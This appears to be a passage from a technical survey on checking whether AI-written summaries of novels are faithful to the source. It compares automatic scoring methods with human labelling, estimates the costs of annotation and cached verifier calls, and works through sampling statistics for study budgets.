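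In one method, which followed FABLES, ChatGPT split each summary into claims and GPT-4 labelled each claim. A summary passed only if all its claims passed. The table compares this method with others run on all 96 summaries, using both the first annotators' labels and the expanded labels, which add errors those annotators missed.

| Method | Summaries called faithful | Balanced accuracy, first labels | Balanced accuracy, expanded labels |
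|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims, GPT-4 | 53% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| One verdict, GPT-4 | 71% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| One verdict with reasoning, Claude 3 | 90% | 59.8% | 56.1% |
| One verdict with reasoning, Mixtral | 97% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| MiniCheck | 18% | 45.9% | 46.9% |

Checking separate claims worked best, though not well. Measured against the expanded labels, it caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejected 10 of the 36 faithful ones. MiniCheck caught 48 of the 60 but wrongly rejected 31 of the 36. Depending on the method it chose, a company could have reported that 18% or 97% of the same summaries were faithful.

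UniEval and AlignScore return a number, so Subbiah and colleagues had to choose a cut-off between faithful and unfaithful. They chose it using 33 summaries by older models and then tested it on 63 by newer ones. Against the first labels, UniEval's balanced accuracy fell from 68.9% to 45.4%, and AlignScore's from 64.4% to 49.9%. A cut-off that works for older models may therefore fail for newer ones.

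### Comparisons from 2026

Nguyen and colleagues tested LongSumEval on seven collections of documents, using two models. With the larger model, its correlation with people's judgments of consistency was 0.485 on scientific papers, but between 0.03 and 0.27 on government reports, depending on how it compared answers.

The values for these two collections are consistent with a ranking of 12 summarization systems, not of individual summaries. With 12 systems, a Kendall's tau of 0.485 means that the score puts 49 of the 66 pairs of systems in the same order as people did. This kind of agreement is weak evidence that the score can find a bad summary.

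A companion paper, *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared 14 scores on the same seven collections and found none that was reliable on all of them. SummaC did best on the scientific papers, with a correlation of 0.70, but its correlation on patents was near zero. Prompted models with 7 to 32 billion parameters gave uneven results on long documents.

Both papers say the scientific papers average about 27,000 words. These figures are probably character counts, since the same tables list ordinary news articles at around 2,000 "words". The true average would then be under 5,000 words, much shorter than a novel.

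*LongNovel*, from August 2026, gets closer. At its longest setting, models judged 100 summaries, half of them faithful, of texts of about 100,000 tokens drawn from novels and chapter collections. When the models gave one overall verdict per summary, DeepSeek-v4-flash had a balanced accuracy of 83%, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. MiniCheck scored 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The text was about three times too long for MiniCheck's context window, so its low score may reflect a failure to process the input more than poor judgment.

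The benchmark also tested retrieval, checking each small piece of a summary against matching parts of the text. A summary passed only if every piece did, so small error rates add up. Retrieval hardly changed GPT-5.2's result at 100,000 tokens (75%) but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 67% to 50%.

The 83% accuracy is encouraging, but the researchers planted many of the errors. Nearly every FABLES summary had at least one faulty claim, so a verdict that fails a summary for any error would not help readers choose between them.

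Entailment scores still have trouble with invented details. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared them with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best score had a correlation of 0.30 with the overall ratings. Agreement was weakest on unsupported claims, which for a novel are claims about things absent from the book.

### Choosing a score for the job

The easiest use of automatic scores is ranking systems, because averaging over many summaries reduces random error. Suppose two models' true average scores are 0.80 and 0.90, and a score is typically off by 0.20 on any one summary. With 100 summaries per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.20 × √(2/100) = 0.03, so the better model will almost certainly score higher. With 26 books, it is 0.055, so the ranking is less certain. *CHI* (2026), which proposes its own score, considers a correlation above 0.6 between systems'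 average scores and human ratings sufficient for choosing a model.

Averaging over many books does not remove bias, though. BARTScore would still favor a model that copies sentences. Tests of whether a score can rank summarizers should therefore use novels, and the summarizers should differ in style as well as accuracy. FABLES has only five systems, or ten pairs, too few to establish that a score ranks book summarizers correctly. Human labels could also distort the results if people judge whole summaries by their average sentence, as *Averaging Bias* argues, because a score that averages sentences would then look better than one that catches a single serious error.

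A score used to flag individual claims should be judged by its precision and recall on those claims, measured against readers' labels. A high correlation between systems can't replace these measurements. LongDocFACTScore and MiniCheck can score sentences separately, but none of the comparisons above shows how many false claims they would catch in a book summary. Whole-book verifiers and methods that trace claims through intermediate summaries have at least been tested for this. Snippet-based scores might help with names and places, but a low score for a claim about a motive or a gradual change should be read as "not found" rather than "false".

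A score used to track regressions, where a new version of a summarizer is worse than the old one, must stay stable when only the wording changes and drop when the facts change. Jeong and colleagues tested the second requirement by planting errors in every sentence of human-written movie summaries. NarrativeFactScore fell from 95 to 41, while BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words with those in a reference summary, fell only from 100 to 92.

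A team can run both tests on its own books. It keeps the books, scoring model and settings fixed, then scores the current summaries, paraphrased copies and copies with planted errors. If paraphrasing alone moves the average by 0.05, a drop of 0.04 after a model update is no cause for alarm. After a larger drop, readers should label claims from both versions, because the new model may only have stopped copying sentences from the book.

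## What a check costs and how to reduce the work

Automatic methods still need readers to label some of the claims, and paying readers accounted for about 95% of what Kim and colleagues spent on producing and labelling the FABLES summaries.

### The FABLES bill

| Item | Total | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling by readers | $5,200 | $200 per book, $40 per summary, $1.65 per claim |
| Generating 130 summaries | $288 | $2.22 per summary |
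| Splitting them into 3,158 claims | $8 | A quarter of a cent per claim |
| Whole-book check of 723 claims, GPT-4 Turbo | $720 | $1.00 per claim |
| Whole-book check of 723 claims, Claude 3 Opus | $1,070 | $1.48 per claim |

Each book took an annotator about 11 hours, or five and a half minutes per claim. The $5,200 bill equals 26 payments of $200, so it apparently leaves out the second readers of two books, the e-books and the researchers' time. It also excludes pay for reading. An average FABLES book has about 91,000 words, which would take ten hours to read at 150 words a minute. Paying for those hours at the same rate would nearly double the bill.

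The flat fee averaged about $18 an hour, but the hours varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.3. An annotator who needed 17 hours earned less than $12 an hour, while one who finished in five earned $40. A flat fee therefore gives annotators a reason to rush. Krishna and colleagues instead paid their freelancers $15 to $20 an hour.

Annotators in one study of short stories needed a median of 41 seconds to judge a clause, about an eighth of the average time per claim in FABLES. Novels take longer to search, and FABLES annotators also had to explain their labels and quote evidence. Annotators could instead give only a chapter reference when a claim is plainly correct. If that cut the time for 90 of a book's 120 claims from 5.4 minutes each to 3, it would save 3.6 hours, or about $65.

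### What a machine check costs now

The cost of a whole-book verifier depends mainly on how many times it reads the book. The seven books in the 2024 test averaged 98,000 tokens, so reading the full book for each of 723 claims took about 71 million tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists GPT-4 Turbo at $10 per million input tokens, which puts the total at $710, close to the $720 that Kim and colleagues reported. The Claude bill implies a price of about $15 per million tokens.

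Claude 3 Opus cost only 10% less per claim than a reader, even though the test used fairly short books. For a book of average length (121,000 tokens), it would have cost $1.82 per claim, more than a reader would.

Prices per token have fallen since then, but caching has reduced the cost much more. The provider stores the processed book after the first call and charges a small fraction of the normal price when later calls reuse it. The table shows the cost per claim for an average FABLES book with five summaries of 24 claims each. The costs are based on an assumed 200 tokens for the instructions and claim, and 500 for the answer.

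| Model | Price per million tokens: input / cached input / output | One claim per call, no caching | One claim per call, book cached | 24 claims per call, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | 99¢ | 8.0¢ | 6.2¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | 99¢ | 5.6¢ | 6.2¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | 49¢ | 4.0¢ | 3.1¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | 25¢ | 2.0¢ | 1.5¢ |
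| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | 25¢ | 3.2¢ | 1.5¢ |

The prices come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) and from two Anthropic pages, *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*. The calculation assumes that storing the book costs 1.25 times the normal input price, the rate OpenAI and Anthropic list for other recent models.

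For Opus 5.5, the cached cost works out like this:

- Storing the book once costs 0.121 million × $5 = $0.61.
- Using it for the other 119 claims costs 119 × 0.121 million × $0.20 = $2.88.
- The instructions, claims and answers cost $1.30.

Checking 120 claims costs $4.79, or 4 cents each, about a fortieth of what a reader cost per claim in FABLES. At that rate, checking all 3,158 claims would cost about $126.

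Several details can change the bill:

- **Time limits.** Anthropic keeps a stored book for five minutes, or for an hour at a higher storage price, so all the claims about one book should go out together.
- **Delayed processing.** Both companies halve their prices for jobs that can wait. At Anthropic this discount combines with caching, but some requests may run after the stored copy has expired.
- **Very long books.** According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, input costs double once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, or about 200,000 words. The longest FABLES book is just under that limit. Anthropic has no such surcharge on its recent models.
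- **Long answers.** If Opus 5.5 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per claim instead of 500, the cost would rise from 4 cents to 13.

Small models cost even less. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens in September 2026, so reading the average book with it costs 1.2 cents without caching.

Caching also makes retrieval less likely to save money. Each claim needs different passages, so the provider cannot reuse them. With Opus 5.5, a cached book of 121,000 tokens costs as much as about 6,000 new tokens. A search that returned 30,000 tokens per claim would cost five times as much as using the whole cached book.

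### Several claims in one call

Checking a summary's 24 claims in one call means the model reads the book once instead of 24 times. But *Judged in Company* (2026) found that a model's verdict on one item can depend on the other items in the prompt. Accuracy on a labelled sample understates this problem, because verdicts that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong. Repeating the check with the claims in a different order and taking a vote doesn't remove the effect of grouping those claims together, and the model has to read the book again each time.

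That work did not test claims about novels, but one claim from a summary could easily affect how a verifier judges another. For example, a verifier that sees "Mara's brother drowns" next to "Mara blames herself for her brother's drowning" may treat the first claim as support for the second.

*Judged in Company* recommends one item per prompt, and its formula for input costs shows why this is now affordable. Suppose the book has *S* tokens, each claim adds *L*, and cached tokens cost a fraction *c* of the normal price. Ignoring the cost of storing the book, the input cost per claim is equivalent to:

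*cS* + *L* tokens with caching and one claim per call

*S*/*k* + *L* tokens with *k* claims per call and no caching

Grouping is cheaper only if *k*, the number of claims per call, is greater than 1/*c*, which is 10 for Sonnet 5.5, 20 for Opus 5.5 and 40 for Fable 5.2. Grouping and caching together would cut the cost for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 cents per claim, but the extra saving of less than $3 per book hardly justifies the risk.

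The saving from grouping claims may matter more for very large jobs. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, put 20 claims in each call, with two retrieved passages per claim. This cost $0.95 per 1,000 claims and was 77.0% accurate. Using four passages per claim raised accuracy to 79.3% and the cost to $1.28. A useful test before grouping claims about books is to check a few hundred separately, then in two different random groupings, and count how many verdicts change.

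### Checking only some of the claims

Readers can also save time by labelling a random sample of each summary's claims. Krishna and colleagues tested this on clause judgments they had already collected, drawing 1,000 random subsets. When they used half of each summary's clauses, the ranking of the summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses. Ignoring ties, about 5% to 11% of pairs of summaries switched order.

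The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% that halving a sample normally adds to random error. For the science-fiction stories, clause ratings varied less than whole-summary ratings even when annotators judged only a tenth of the clauses. For biomedical papers, clause ratings varied more than whole-summary ratings once annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

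Labelling only half the claims in a 24-clause summary would save a little over a third of the time, because the first five clauses take about 116 seconds each and later ones take about 41. At these speeds, 24 clauses would take about 23 minutes and 12 would take about 14.

#### Why sampling misses rare errors

Suppose a summary has 24 claims and only one is false. If a reader checks a random 12, the chance of missing the false one is 12/24 = 50%. For *f* false claims among *n*, the chance that a sample of *b* misses them all is:

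P(miss) = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

Here C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. With two false claims, the chance of missing both is (12 × 11) / (24 × 23) = 24%. With three, the chance of missing all three is 11%.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies how adding true claims to a text affects checks like this, in which a text passes if every sampled claim is supported. If one claim is false and a reader checks a sample of five, a ten-claim summary passes half the time. An 80-claim summary passes 94% of the time, because the sample is less likely to include the false claim.

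Checking only a sample of claims inflates the strict score, which is the share of summaries with no errors. If 98% of claims are correct and errors are independent, 62% of 24-claim summaries have no errors, but 78% would appear to have none if only 12 claims were checked. Random sampling doesn't bias the average share of correct claims, because overestimates and underestimates balance out. Sampling is therefore suitable for comparing models over many summaries, but not for certifying any single summary. Krishna and colleagues gave a similar warning about summaries with few errors, though they thought it did not matter for the systems of 2023, which made many errors.

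### More books, more annotators or more claims

A study with some money left over can add books, add annotators or label more of each summary. The best choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from. For a single model's average score, a simple formula is:

standard error = √[(*D*² + *A*²/*a* + *C*²/*m*) / *n*]

- *n* is the number of books, *a* the number of annotators per book and *m* the number of different claims labelled per book.
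- *D* is how much the model's true score varies from book to book.
- *A* is how much annotators vary in strictness.
- *C* is the random variation from one claim to the next.

Suppose *D* is 6 percentage points and *A* is 5. If about 90% of claims are correct, *C* is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, or 30 points. The study starts with 20 books, one annotator per book and 12 of the 24 claims in each summary. It has the resources to double the number of labels.

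| Plan | Labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 240 | 2.6 |
| 40 books | 480 | 1.8 |
| Two annotators per book, same 12 claims | 480 | 2.5 |
| Two annotators per book, 12 different claims each | 480 | 2.1 |
| All 24 claims, one annotator | 480 | 2.2 |

Adding books helps most because it reduces all three kinds of variation. But each new book also means buying an e-book, cleaning its text and finding a suitable reader. If this adds $30 per book and a label costs $1.65, the money for the 240 extra labels would cover only eight more books. The standard error would then be 2.2 points, no better than if every claim in the original 20 books were labelled.

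Having a second annotator label the same claims adds little precision, but it is the only way to measure how often annotators agree. Krishna and colleagues gave each annotator a different random sample because doing so produced more accurate scores. A sensible compromise is to give two annotators mostly different claims and a few in common.

### Combining machine and human checks

An automatic verifier can check every claim first, so that readers spend most of their time on the doubtful ones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) divides the work similarly between two programs. An entailment model accepts a claim if it is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports it, and a language model that takes more compute judges the rest. With novels, readers should also label a random sample of the claims that the verifier accepted.

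Suppose a new study has two models each summarize 30 recent novels. This gives 60 summaries and 1,440 claims. Suppose also that 5% of the claims (72) are unfaithful, and that the verifier catches 75% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones.

1. The verifier flags 122 claims, of which 54 are unfaithful and 68 are false alarms.
2. It accepts 1,318 claims, of which 18 are unfaithful.
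3. Readers label all 122 flagged claims and five accepted claims from each summary, or 300 in all.
4. The readers find about four unfaithful claims among the 300. Scaling up gives 4 × 1,318/300 ≈ 18 missed errors, so the estimated total is 72.

The scaling in the last step is necessary because the readers labelled every flagged claim but fewer than a quarter of the others. Of the 422 labelled claims, 58 (14%) are unfaithful, which is nearly three times the true rate.

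The budget below pays everyone $20 an hour. It allows seven minutes per claim instead of five and a half, because a reader who labels only 14 claims per book spends a larger share of their time getting started.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| E-books | 30 at $15 | $450 |
| Cleaning the texts and checking the claim lists | 20 hours | $400 |
| Screening and training 15 readers | 15 hours | $300 |
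| Generating and splitting the summaries | Opus 5.5 prices | $35 |
| Machine check of 1,440 claims | Opus 5.5 prices, book cached | $70 |
| Labelling 422 claims | 49 hours | $985 |
| Reading each summary as a whole | 60 at 15 minutes | $300 |
| Second labels for 150 claims | 30 books at one hour | $600 |
| Settling disagreements | 5 hours | $100 |
| **Total** | | **$3,240** |

The second labels cover five claims per book, one flagged and four accepted. The study should report agreement separately for flagged and accepted claims, since flagged ones are probably harder to judge. If a book has no second reader, hiring one would cost about $200. It is cheaper to take ten claims each from 15 books that already have two readers.

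Labelling all 1,440 claims by hand would take 132 hours and bring the total cost to about $4,825, so the machine pass saves a third of the cost. But the estimate of missed errors depends on only four claims. The true number of missed errors could be from about 5 to 45, which puts the overall error rate between 4% and 7%. The actual range is wider because claims about the same book are related. For a study this small, labelling everything may be worth the extra $1,600.

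The machine check saves much more in a larger study. With 20 summarizers instead of two, the same 30 books would yield 14,400 claims, and labelling them all would cost $26,400. If the verifier performed as before, labelling the roughly 1,220 flagged claims and 1,000 of the accepted ones would cost about $5,200. The machine check would add about $520, making the total 78% less than the cost of labelling every claim. The larger sample of accepted claims would also give a more precise estimate of how many errors the verifier missed.
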